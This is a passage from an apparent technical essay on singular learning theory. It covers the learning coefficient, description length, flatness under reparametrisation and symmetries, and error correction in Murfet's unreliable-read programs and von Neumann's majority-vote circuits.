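The volume law can replace the ellipsoid in the two-part code. In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a two-part code whose excess length is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The excess is the extra length compared with a code built from the true distribution of the data, which needs no description of the model. O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded, with high probability, as n grows. When m is 1, each doubling of the data adds about λ bits to the excess, compared with d/2 bits in the classical formula.

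In the proof, the sender and receiver share a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model lies within a KL divergence of ε from some entry. The codeword for an entry has length log(total volume / V), where V is the volume of the parameter settings whose distributions lie within ε of that entry. Entries whose neighbourhoods fill more of parameter space therefore get shorter codewords. The neighbourhoods can overlap, so these lengths are only approximately right for a real code, but Urdshals and colleagues say that a careful choice of entries keeps the difference small.

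The sender then finds the distribution in the model that fits the data best, transmits the codeword for the nearest entry on the list, and encodes the data with that entry. The excess length has three parts:

- the codeword
- n times the KL divergence of the chosen entry from the truth
- the difference between this expected cost and the actual cost on the particular sample

If ε is proportional to 1/n, the last two parts stay bounded with high probability. The best-fitting distribution's divergence from the truth is of order 1/n, the list adds another multiple of 1/n, and a standard inequality limits the effect of the particular sample.

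Only the codeword's length still grows with n. The chosen entry depends on the data, but the volume around it matches the volume around the truth up to a constant factor in the tolerance, so the volume law applies. With ε = a/n for a constant a, the law gives a length of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The theorem requires independent observations from a fixed distribution that the model can represent exactly. The parameter space must be closed and bounded, and the loss must be analytic. Urdshals and colleagues also assume a finite set of outcomes, each with at least some fixed positive probability, but they say the set is finite only to simplify the exposition.

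They consider the independence assumption a more serious weakness, because successive words in a text depend on each other. For the initial training of a language model, they suggest treating each chunk of text that fills the context window as one observation. This is reasonable if training draws the chunks independently, but it doesn't cover abilities the model gains from later fine-tuning. The assumption that the model contains the truth is also false for real text, so the theorem is at best an idealisation for language models.

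The result shows that a suitable code exists but doesn't give a practical way to compress a network. The shared list would be enormous, and the sender would need to know the volume around each entry. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available.

### Trading accuracy against flatness

A Bayesian calculation leads to the same terms without any code. The free energy is minus the logarithm of MacKay's evidence. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives Watanabe's formula for it as

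F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where L is the average loss on the data at the true setting. The free energy is also the length of a bits-back message when the sender uses the exact posterior. The coin from the previous section has one parameter and λ = 1/2, so the formula gives a leading excess of ½ log₂ 10,000 = 6.64 bits for 10,000 tosses. The exact excess was 6.32 bits, so the terms that the formula leaves out amount to about a third of a bit.

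Lau and colleagues derive a similar formula for the region around a single minimum, using the local loss and the local λ. They assume that no equally good setting nearby is more degenerate than the minimum itself. They also need a condition on how much the loss varies between observations, called relatively finite variance, which holds automatically when the model contains the true distribution. They say it is unclear whether this condition is reasonable for real data.

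The local formula determines which of two minima a Bayesian learner prefers, because the region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. Suppose one solution is flatter than another, with a λ lower by 10, but its loss is 0.01 nats higher. It needs 0.01n more nats to describe the data and 10 ln n fewer to describe the parameters. With 1,000 examples, that is 10 more nats for the data and 69 fewer for the parameters, so the odds favour the flatter solution by more than 10²⁵ to one. The two solutions are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. With 100,000, the flatter solution needs 1,000 more nats for the data and only 115 fewer for the parameters, so the learner strongly prefers the solution with the lower loss.

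Singular learning theory calls such a switch a phase transition. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and others, who observed loss falling as λ rose in a toy network. This happened both when they gave a Bayesian learner more data and when they trained the network longer by gradient descent. Only the Bayesian case has mature theoretical explanations.

The crossover at 9,100 examples also leaves out the bounded terms, which can be very large in a big network. Suppose a million directions curve at both minima, and the more accurate minimum is 1% more sharply curved in each of them. The curvature term then favours the flatter solution by about 5,000 nats, which moves the crossover to about 511,000 examples. The 1% difference in curvature matters much more here than a difference of 10 in λ, although the curvature difference would still become irrelevant with enough data.

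### Is the limit relevant to real networks?

The learning coefficient describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, but a finite data set corresponds to a tolerance above zero. The loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂² on the same square curves in both directions, so λ is 1. But at a tolerance of 0.0001, the second weight can take any value with almost no effect on the loss, and locating the region takes 6.6 bits, the same as if that weight did not exist. The second weight noticeably affects the volume only when the tolerance falls below about 0.000001, which corresponds to roughly a million examples. With less data, the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/2.

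Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that this problem is severe in neural networks. He considers a network with 128 hidden units and 256 weights that learns to output zero for every input. Each unit applies the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve. The network's output is a sum of components of increasing complexity, called Hermite modes, and the loss is the sum of their squared sizes. In a tanh network, these sizes shrink very quickly with complexity, so detecting the higher modes' effect on the loss takes enormous amounts of data.

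In Vaintrob's original calculation, the limiting value of λ was 64, but the network would approach it only with an astronomically large data set. With a realistic amount of data, the network therefore has far fewer effective degrees of freedom than in the limit. Vaintrob estimated the effective λ at different values of n by sampling settings near the solution. In theory, the value is constant once n is large enough, but his estimates kept growing, roughly as the square of log n. He warns that this kind of sampling is finicky and that the measurement could be flawed.

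A commenter pointed out that the true λ is much smaller than that value, and Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email. Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the limiting formula applies only at very large n. The commenter was inclined to agree but hadn't checked the mathematics. A lower limit takes less data to reach, so the original estimate of the data required is no longer valid, though the general objection still stands.

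The commenter also noted that the argument depends on λ growing with the network's width. In a two-layer linear network that learns zero, λ does not depend on the width, and Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower in this case. He also accepted that the limiting geometry can be informative for highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic networks, and for models with around 20 parameters.

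His other objection is that the singularity has to be exact. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the theory gives the right answer for large enough n, but only if the loss with infinite data has exactly the assumed form. Adding 0.000001(w₁² + w₂²) to w₁²w₂² would barely change the good region at a tolerance of 0.0001, but would raise λ from 1/2 to 1.

Murfet had already conceded part of this in his interview with Filan, saying that the predicted phase transitions might not occur in real systems because the lower-order terms are unknown. He regards the evidence from toy models as solid but says the relevance to very large models is still uncertain.

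Another reply is that researchers who estimate λ in real networks already do so at a finite scale. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the estimation method's temperature setting controls the resolution at which it measures the loss landscape. A commenter offered that paper as an answer to Vaintrob, who replied that it still describes only the landscape's geometry and doesn't address his objection. He does accept the finite-scale estimates as valid measures of how large the low-loss region is. The disagreement is about whether a singularity explains those estimates, so it doesn't affect the count of nearby settings at a stated tolerance.

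## Does the count change when the same model is written in other coordinates?

Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalisation, because settings that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Their main example is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, including inputs it was not trained on.

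The curvatures do change, shrinking by a factor of α² in the first layer and growing by the same factor in the second. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalents whose largest curvature is as large as we like. Ignoring a few steep directions doesn't help, because rescaling a deeper network can make all its nonzero curvatures arbitrarily large at once, except for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer.

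### One function at two settings

Suppose the target output of the two-weight network from the previous section is now its input, so its mean squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero error. At any zero-error setting, the only nonzero curvature is 2(w₁² + w₂²). The table compares the two settings at a tolerance of 0.01, and its bit counts use a standard Gaussian prior on each weight.

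| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 4 | 200 |
| Largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Area reachable along straight lines | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bits to locate the whole connected region | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Bits to locate the part reachable along straight lines | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second row is the ε-sharpness from the first section, without its normalising factor. At (10, 0.1) the second weight is 0.1, so a step of length 0.1 can reduce it to zero, and the network then outputs zero for every input.

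The area does not change, because the rescaling stretches one axis by a factor of ten and shrinks the other by the same factor. It also keeps straight lines straight, so it preserves the area reachable along them. Fan and colleagues calculated this area for the same model and found that it did not depend on the scale. They were unsure whether this holds in higher dimensions, but a formula from Dinh and colleagues shows that, for this kind of rescaling, it holds only when the two layers have the same number of weights. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α multiplies volume by α^(n₁−n₂). With 100 weights in the first layer and 10 in the second, doubling the first layer and halving the second multiplies the volume by 2^90. Measured by uniform volume, the region would then take 90 fewer bits to locate, although the function is the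 same.

In their experiments, Fan and colleagues multiply each random change by the size of the layer or filter it affects, so a layer with weights ten times larger receives changes ten times larger. This compensates for rescaling but replaces uniform volume with a different measure. When they left out this correction in a test on handwritten digits, the trends were the same but the results varied more between runs.

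The two settings lie on the same curved band of good settings, which contains 1.3% of the prior's mass. If we count the whole connected region, as Dinh and colleagues do, we get the same number of bits from either setting. The straight-line rule that Scherlis and Belrose use gives different answers, because the part of the band reachable from (10, 0.1) along straight lines within it lies where the prior density is very low. With a Gaussian prior, their local volume therefore changes under rescaling, because it penalizes large weights regardless of what the network computes.

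### Renaming the weights

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish symmetries from changes of coordinates. A symmetry, such as the rescaling above, moves one parameter setting to another in the same space. A change of coordinates, or reparametrisation, describes the same model with different parameter values, as when we locate a point by a distance and an angle instead of two lengths.

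Suppose a weight w has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the loss has two minima, with good regions from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1. Each region contains 20% of the prior, so each takes 2.3 bits to locate. When we describe the same weight by u = w³, the regions run from 0.064 to 0.216 and from 0.512 to 1, so their widths are 0.152 and 0.488. If we took u to be uniform, they would take 2.7 and 1.0 bits. The curvatures also change. If the minima are at w = 0.5 and w = 0.9 and both have a curvature of 2 in w, their curvatures in u are 3.6 and 0.34. Dinh and colleagues' second objection is that we can make either of two minima the flatter one by choosing the coordinates, without affecting how well its function generalises.

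The prior mass stays the same if we convert the prior to the new coordinates. A uniform prior on w becomes a density of u^(−2/3)/3 on u, which is high near zero, and it assigns 20% to each region. Bits-back coding is invariant for the same reason. Its net cost depends on the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density, and a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues point out that KL divergence is invariant, and suspect that the problem arose when people used arguments about KL divergence to justify claims about flatness. Their objection therefore applies to curvature and uniform volume, but not to the number of bits under a correctly converted prior.

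Kristiadi and colleagues show that curvature can also be invariant. Curvature is the rise in loss per squared distance, so it depends on a metric, a rule that assigns lengths to small changes in the weights. Most authors use ordinary distance without saying so, then use it again in the new coordinates, where it assigns different lengths to the same changes. If G is the matrix of the metric and H is the Hessian at a minimum, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H do not change if we convert both matrices to the new coordinates. In the example, the metric in u is 1/(3w²)². Dividing the curvatures 3.6 and 0.34 by the metric's values at the two minima gives 2 in both cases.

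The error can be large enough to matter in practice. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a small network and used the Hessian to estimate its log evidence at −212.7 nats. They then rewrote the same network with weight normalisation, which stores each group of weights as a length and a direction, and naively repeated the calculation. The estimate fell by 14.4 nats (21 bits) to −227.1, although the fit to the data was unchanged. Part of the gap arose because the new description has more parameters than the network has degrees of freedom.

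This solution doesn't answer the first objection, as Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge by leaving symmetries to future work. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in any coordinates, and their largest curvatures remain 4 and 200 with ordinary distance on the original weights.

### Why the learning coefficient survives

Both kinds of change leave the learning coefficient λ, the exponent with which the good region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, the same. On a bounded region, a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies volume by a factor between two positive constants, so the new volume lies between two fixed multiples of the old one at every tolerance. In the volume law stated by Urdshals and colleagues, such multiples can affect the constant c but not λ or the multiplicity. The same argument applies to replacing uniform volume with any prior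 whose density is smooth and positive near the minimum. Rescaling the layers is a smooth invertible map that leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

The conditions are necessary. If the loss is w² and we write w = u³, the loss becomes u⁶, and under uniform volume in u the value of λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The inverse map, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero because it is infinitely steep there. If we instead convert the uniform measure on w to a measure on u, its density is proportional to u², and the rule from the previous section gives the original value, λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2.

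The constant can still matter when the data set is finite. If new coordinates double the scale of every weight but we keep the old prior density, the number of bits changes by about one per weight, or a million for a million weights. This difference does not grow with the data set, because λ is invariant.

### Which measure should we use?

The number of bits needed to locate a region depends on the chosen measure, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. We could, for example, use the distribution that initialises the network, or Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to √|I(θ)|, the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that Jeffreys' prior is uniform if we measure volume with the Fisher information as the metric. It spreads its mass evenly over distinguishable distributions, whatever coordinates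 we use.

One model of a coin uses its weight w as the probability of heads and another uses w³, with w uniform between 0 and 1 in both. Specifying that the probability of heads is below 0.001 takes 10.0 bits in the first model but 3.3 in the second, where any w below 0.1 meets this condition. Jeffreys' prior gives this range of probabilities 2.0% of its mass in both models, or 5.6 bits, so it does not reflect the far larger share of parameter space that the range occupies in the second model.

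For a neural network, a Jeffreys prior would remove the architecture's bias toward some functions. If the weights of the two-weight network have standard Gaussian priors, their product has a 3.6% probability of lying within 0.01 of zero and a 0.27% probability of lying within 0.01 of one. It therefore takes 4.8 bits to locate the function that outputs zero and 8.5 bits to locate the one that copies its input. If the outputs have Gaussian noise of fixed size, equal changes in the product are equally easy to detect, so a Jeffreys prior on the product would give both functions the same mass.

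Urdshals and colleagues deliberately avoid this by basing their codeword lengths on parameter volume rather than on a uniform distribution over the model's distributions, like the one Jeffreys' prior gives for a regular model. Scherlis and Belrose also want to keep the architecture's preference, because they suspect it helps networks generalise. They suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, partly undo this preference and so may generalise worse.

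Jeffreys' prior also fails on the weights of the two-weight network. At every setting, the weights can move in one direction without changing the output, so the Fisher matrix has a determinant of zero and the prior's density is zero everywhere. The prior only makes sense on the product of the weights, and large networks rarely have such a simple quantity that identifies each distinct function. A Gaussian initialisation prior avoids this problem, but the resulting description length depends on the architecture and initial distribution as well as the function.

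### Measures of sharpness that ignore rescaling

Other researchers have kept curvature and tried to remove its dependence on scale. *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (2019) defines a version of the Hessian that rescaling does not change. By this measure, training with large batches of examples still leads to sharper minima than training with small ones, so that earlier finding was not just an effect of scale. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) constructs measures for layers and single neurons. Multiplying a layer's weights by a factor divides its curvatures by the factor squared, and these factors cancel in the measures. In the two-weight network, the curvature along w₁ is 2w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 2 at both settings. Such measures count relative errors in the weights instead of absolute ones.

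*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two invariant measures from earlier work, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. The norm measures model complexity using information geometry, and its invariance depends on assumptions about the architecture.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the entropy of the normalised Hessian eigenvalues to measure how evenly the total curvature is spread over directions. It claims invariance under scaling, though not under nonlinear changes of coordinates. But normalising only cancels a factor that all the curvatures share, and the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues affects each layer differently. Suppose a network outputs w₃(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and should output x₁, where the inputs are uncorrelated, each with mean square 1. At (w₁, w₂, w₃) = (1, 0, 1), the curvatures are 4, 2 and 0. At the equivalent setting (10, 0, 0.1), they are about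 200, 0.02 and 0, so the entropy is lower because nearly all of the curvature is in one direction.

A more general approach uses the Fisher information as the metric. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) claims that the resulting sharpness is invariant under any smooth change of parameters that preserves the function. It cites a theorem by Čencov that singles out the Fisher metric as the only one with a certain statistical invariance. Kristiadi and colleagues object that in networks with more parameters than they need, the Fisher matrix is singular and so isn't a valid metric. In practice, people add a small constant to make it invertible, but the result no longer measures distances between distributions. Even in regular models, if the loss is −log p, the measure can't distinguish between minima where the model reproduces the true distribution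 exactly. The Hessian H at each of these minima equals the Fisher matrix G, so G⁻¹H is always the identity matrix.

The most recent work treats all settings related by a symmetry as a single point in a space called a quotient. For the two-weight network with positive weights, each point corresponds to a value of the product of the weights. If distance is the ordinary difference between products, the curvature is 2 for both settings. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, apply the idea to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, whose attention layers have symmetries beyond simple rescaling. They measure sharpness along geodesics, the shortest paths in the quotient. A first-order approximation of these paths gives existing "adaptive" sharpness measures, but da Silva and colleagues needed higher-order terms to recover a correlation with generalisation.

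*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines distance by how much the outputs on the training examples change. This separates directions that are flat because of a symmetry from directions in which the function changes but the loss barely does. The method applies only at settings where nothing but symmetries leaves the outputs unchanged, which excludes the crossing at the origin that allows the zero function to be located with so few bits. It also requires a lot of data, because with n examples and one output each, at most n independent directions can change the outputs. A network with a million weights and 1,000 rescaling symmetries would therefore need at least 999,000 examples.

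*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, September 2026) defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient. For a squared-error loss and a network that fits every training example exactly, this trace equals the average squared gradient of the outputs, so it measures how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters that remain after symmetries are removed. Miyagawa proves that if stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is stable near such a solution, the trace is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. In a test on a network with ten hidden units, 11 of 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate were stable, and all 11 satisfied the bound.

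After removing the symmetries, we still have to choose a metric. Miyagawa's definition starts from a fixed metric on the quotient. If the correct product in the two-weight network were 2, for example, the curvature would be 2 with distance measured by the product and 8 with distance measured by its logarithm. A quotient also discards the volume along each symmetry. Flatness on the quotient therefore measures how precisely we must specify the function, while the number of bits needed to locate the function under a prior also depends on how many parameter settings implement it.

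## How can error correction make a model flat without fewer parameters?

In a regular model, every weight that affects the output adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ, so the only way to lower λ is to use fewer weights. Murfet's online post *Simple versus short* (2024) describes another way. A computation can use a parameter and still recover from small errors in it, and such a parameter adds less than ½.

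Murfet warned against assuming that λ corresponds to any simple notion of description length, because no theorem then connected the two for models like neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues proved one the following year, so a parameter that adds less to λ also takes fewer bits to describe.

### A program with unreliable reads

Murfet's example is a computer program, not a neural network. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows the instructions on one of its tapes. The instructions are discrete symbols, which can't be changed slightly, so there is no volume around a program to measure. Murfet creates such a volume by letting the machine misread its instructions. Each entry on the tape has its own chance of being misread, and the parameter space contains every combination of these chances. The original program is the setting where all the chances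 are zero.

The machine draws a new random result each time it reads an entry, so a misread affects only that read. An entry the program never uses can have any p without affecting the output. For other entries, the largest tolerable p depends on what the program does with the result.

The calculations below use P² as the loss, where P is the chance that the final output is wrong. The KL divergence behaves like P² when the observed answers contain a little noise and P is small. Murfet and Troiani (2026) prove in *Programs as Singularities* that using P² in place of the KL divergence leaves λ unchanged. Without noise, the divergence would be proportional to P, which would double each λ calculated below for a program but would not affect the comparisons between programs.

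### One entry, read three times

Suppose a program has to output the bit in one entry of its code and reads that entry once. If the read fails with probability p, the output is wrong with probability P = p, and the loss is p². At a tolerance of 0.0001, p can be at most 0.01. If the prior for p is uniform between 0 and 1, the good region makes up 1% of the prior and takes 6.6 bits to locate. For a tolerance ε, p can be at most √ε, so λ is ½.

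Another program reads the same entry three times and outputs the majority result. It gives the wrong answer only if at least two reads fail, which has probability

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.01, the output is wrong about 0.03% of the time instead of 1%. The loss stays within the tolerance until p reaches 0.059, so locating the good region takes only 4.1 bits. For small p the loss is about 9p⁴, so the largest permitted p shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/4), and λ is ¼. The second program still depends on the entry, because if the machine misread it every time, the output would always be wrong.

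The same reasoning works for any program that corrects up to C misreads of an entry. If the program reads the entry l times, a particular pattern with b misreads has probability p^b (1 − p)^(l−b). Every pattern that produces a wrong output contains at least C + 1 misreads, so for small p, P is at most a constant times p^(C+1). The loss is its square and starts at order 2(C + 1), which gives

λ = 1/(2(C + 1)).

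This assumes that some pattern with exactly C + 1 misreads does change the output. If none does, λ is even smaller.

In his post, Murfet proves that λ is at most 1/(C + 2), which is ⅓ for one corrected error. Each derivative of the loss is a sum of products of two derivatives of the output probabilities, and his proof covers only the orders at which both factors in every product are zero. But a product is zero if either factor is zero, so the derivatives of the loss vanish up to order 2C + 1. Murfet and Troiani use this stronger argument in their theorem about Turing machines.

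More reads further reduce the number of bits needed. With five reads, p can be as high as 0.106, which takes 3.2 bits, and λ is ⅙. As the number of reads grows, λ approaches zero. But p must stay below one half, since otherwise the majority is no better than a guess, so the number of bits never falls below one.

A Bayesian learner can prefer one of these programs to the other even though both give the right answer. If we ignore the bounded terms in the free energy formula, lowering λ by ¼ multiplies a program's odds by 10 after 10,000 examples. If a program protects 100 entries in this way, the factor is 10^100. Murfet concludes that simplicity, as measured by λ, includes robustness to errors.

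### Three stored copies

Repeated reading only helps if the errors differ between reads. If the tape holds the wrong symbol, three reads will all return it. Neural network weights have this problem because a change to a stored weight affects every use of it. One solution is to store separate copies of each weight, but each copy is an additional parameter.

Suppose the program stores three copies of the entry, reads each one once and takes a majority vote. If their misreading chances are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the output is wrong with probability

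P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann used this formula for a component that outputs the majority of its three inputs.

Multiplying all three chances by a small number t multiplies P by about t² and the loss by about t⁴. It also multiplies the volume of a three-dimensional region by t³. Multiplying the tolerance ε by t⁴ therefore multiplies the volume by t³, so the volume is proportional to ε^(3/4) and λ is ¾.

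This scaling argument holds even though part of the good region lies far from the origin. In that part, one copy can be completely unreliable, but the other two must then both have misreading chances of about √ε or less. The volume of this part therefore shrinks in proportion to ε, which is faster than ε^(3/4), so it doesn't affect λ.

For comparison, suppose a program uses three different entries and gives the right answer only if it reads all of them correctly. When the misreading chances are small, P is about p₁ + p₂ + p₃. Scaling the chances by t multiplies the loss by only t², so λ is 3/2. The table compares the four programs, with a uniform prior on every misreading chance.

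| Program | Parameters | λ | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry, read once | 1 | 1/2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| One entry, read three times with a vote | 1 | 1/4 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Three copies, each read once, with a vote | 3 | 3/4 | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| Three entries that must all be right | 3 | 3/2 | 22.5 | 42.4 |

The values of λ are calculated from the volume law, while the bits come from computing the good region's share directly, so the two can be checked against each other. When the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the volume law predicts an increase of 13.3λ bits, or 10.0 bits for the program with three copies. The table shows an increase of 9.9 bits for that program, and the increases for the other three programs are also within 0.1 bits of the prediction.

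The calculation extends to k copies that together correct up to C errors. A wrong output requires at least C + 1 copies to fail, so P begins with products of C + 1 chances. Scaling all the chances by t multiplies the loss by t^(2(C+1)) and the volume by t^k. Therefore

λ = k/(2(C + 1)).

Without error correction, k entries that must all be right have λ = k/2. Correcting one error halves λ, and correcting two reduces it to a third of its original value. The number of parameters stays the same in both cases.

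However, storing copies takes more bits than storing one unprotected entry. A majority vote needs 2C + 1 copies to correct C errors, so λ is ¾ for three copies, ⅚ for five and ⅞ for seven, compared with ½ for a single entry. At a tolerance of 0.0001, three copies take 9.0 bits instead of 6.6, and the total approaches about 11 bits as the number of copies grows. If both solutions are available and fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data will assign more probability to the single entry.

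Two copies are enough if a failed read always returns a blank, because the program can then recognise the failure and use the other copy. The output can be wrong only if both reads fail, so the loss is at most p₁²p₂². This has the same form as the loss w₁²w₂² in the earlier table of four losses, so locating a setting within a tolerance of 0.0001 takes 4.2 bits. That is fewer than for the single entry, although λ is ½ for both.

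### Weights that enter through a sum

Neural networks can also be flat without correcting any errors. Weights that affect the output only through their sum are a simple example.

Suppose a network sums 100 weights, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and the sum must be within 0.01 of zero. Locating the good region takes about 9.5 bits, compared with 664 bits if each weight had to be within 0.01 of zero. The loss is the square of the sum, which curves in only one direction, so λ is ½ regardless of the number of weights.

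Nevertheless, the output is as sensitive to each weight as it would be if that weight were the only one. Changing one weight by 0.02 changes the output by 0.02 unless other weights change to compensate. Independent errors cancel only partly, so if each of the 100 weights has a random error of typical size 0.01, the typical error in their sum is 0.1. Rounding each weight independently therefore loses the saving, as in the earlier example of two weights.

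The misreading chances of a program cannot cancel each other, because none of them can be negative. For the program with three entries that must all be right, the loss is about (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)². Its Hessian has two zero eigenvalues and is the same as for three weights that enter the loss through their sum. But because the weights can cancel each other and the chances cannot, λ is 3/2 for the program and only ½ for the weights.

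Even a vote among weights can be flat mainly because of such compensation. Suppose a network stores three copies of a weight and uses the median, which must be within 0.01 of zero. With the same uniform prior, the good region covers 1.5% of the possible settings and takes 6.1 bits to locate, compared with 6.6 for a single weight. But in about 98% of that region, only the middle weight is accurate, with one of the others too low and the other too high. A small error in the middle weight then changes the output, so the extra copies provide no protection. A large good region therefore does not by itself show that a computation corrects errors.

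### Units that absorb small changes

Saturation is another source of flatness. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its total input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit has a threshold of 0.5, receives an input of 1 through a weight w, and should output 1. Every weight above 0.5 gives exactly the right output. If w has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, these weights make up 25% of the prior, so locating the region takes 2 bits, however small the tolerance.

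The volume stays the same as the tolerance shrinks, so the weight adds nothing to λ. Murfet and Troiani likewise set λ to zero by convention when the loss is constant near a solution. In the post, Murfet calls parameters "irrelevant" if they can vary over some finite range without changing the loss. By that definition the weight w is irrelevant, even though the unit gives the wrong output if w falls to 0.4.

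Smooth units behave similarly at a fixed tolerance. The tanh function approaches 1 for large inputs and is within 0.01 of it for every input above 2.65. If the output only has to be that close to 1, any change that keeps the input above 2.65 is harmless. The output never reaches 1 exactly, so the loss is not perfectly constant, and the weights would matter again at a small enough tolerance.

A threshold unit can also carry out a majority vote. With three inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 whenever at least two inputs are 1. The weights don't have to be precise, because the unit works for every combination of inputs if each weight is below 1.5 and every pair of weights adds up to more than 1.5. With a uniform prior between 0 and 2 on each weight, this region contains 10.5% of the prior probability and takes 3.2 bits to locate. This number of bits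 does not grow with the amount of data, so the voter's own weights need not cancel the benefit of the vote. However, this tolerance only covers errors in the weights, and the vote can still be wrong if the unit itself misfires.

Von Neumann was interested in both kinds of error. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. He also asked how to produce reliable functions from unreliable elements. McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already advised designing networks of neurons so that small changes in thresholds and connections barely disturb their main functions. McCulloch writes in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann took this advice seriously and that it led to his 1952 paper.

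### What correction costs

The simplest way to add error correction to a program is to run it several times and take a majority vote, but three runs take about three times as long as one. Neither λ nor the number of bits needed to locate the good region includes running time, so a slower program can score better on these measures than a faster one that gives the same answers.

The vote itself can also fail. Von Neumann assumed that a majority component gives the wrong output with some fixed probability f, even when its inputs are correct. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

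f + (1 − 2f)(3η² − 2η³).

This is never smaller than f when f is below one half. Von Neumann concluded that, in general, a circuit with a single output line cannot be more reliable than its last component. In the three-read example, a voter that fails 1% of the time would use up the whole tolerance, so the machine would have to read the entry perfectly.

Suppose the program also stores the voting instructions in an unprotected entry, which it misreads with probability f. When f and p are small, P is now about f + 3p². The unprotected entry adds ½ to λ and the protected entry adds ¼, for a total of ¾. At a tolerance of 0.0001, locating the good region takes 11.3 bits, compared with 6.6 for the program that reads its entry once, without a vote.

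The voter reduces λ when it protects more than two entries. If N entries must all be right and the same instructions protect each of them, λ is ½ + N/4, compared with N/2 without correction. For 100 entries, correction reduces λ from 50 to 25.5. The benefit depends on reusing the same voter across much of the program, rather than building a new one for each entry.

In larger circuits, the voters' errors can accumulate. Von Neumann considered a circuit that repeats the triplication and voting many times. If f is below ⅙ and the error rate starts below one half, the error rate settles at about f + 3f². For example, if components fail 8% of the time, it settles at roughly 10%. If f is ⅙ or more, the error rate approaches one half, and the output eventually contains no information about the correct answer.

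These figures apply only if the three inputs to each voter are supposed to agree. In an ordinary circuit, many components combine inputs that can legitimately differ, and each adds to the error. Von Neumann showed how to insert voters so that any circuit works, but his proof required f to be below 0.73%. For a final error rate of 2%, each component could fail at most 0.41% of the time.

Von Neumann's construction also roughly triples the number of components for each step in the circuit's longest chain, so a chain of ten steps would need about 3^10, or 59,000, components. He called this procedure "impractical".

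He then proposed multiplexing, which carries each signal on a large bundle of lines instead of one. The bundle counts as "on" if nearly all its lines are active and as "off" if nearly all are inactive. Each operation can increase the fraction of wrong lines, so the circuit needs restoring components, which group the lines into random triples and replace each triple with its majority value. If 10% of the lines are wrong and the restoring components work perfectly, one round reduces this to about 2.8%.

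Von Neumann estimated that, for circuits built from one particular logic gate, multiplexing works if each gate fails less than 1.07% of the time. A large enough bundle then makes the chance of failure as small as desired. The last component no longer limits the circuit's reliability, because no single component determines the state of a whole bundle.

Multiplexing also requires far fewer extra parts than repeated triplication. Gacs and Reif (1988) credit von Neumann with a way to build a reliable version of any circuit of n perfect components, using a number of unreliable components proportional to n log n. But they add that stored information decays and must be actively maintained, so a reliable computer made entirely of unreliable parts has to do many things in parallel. McCulloch reports that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than he could expect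 to find in a real brain.

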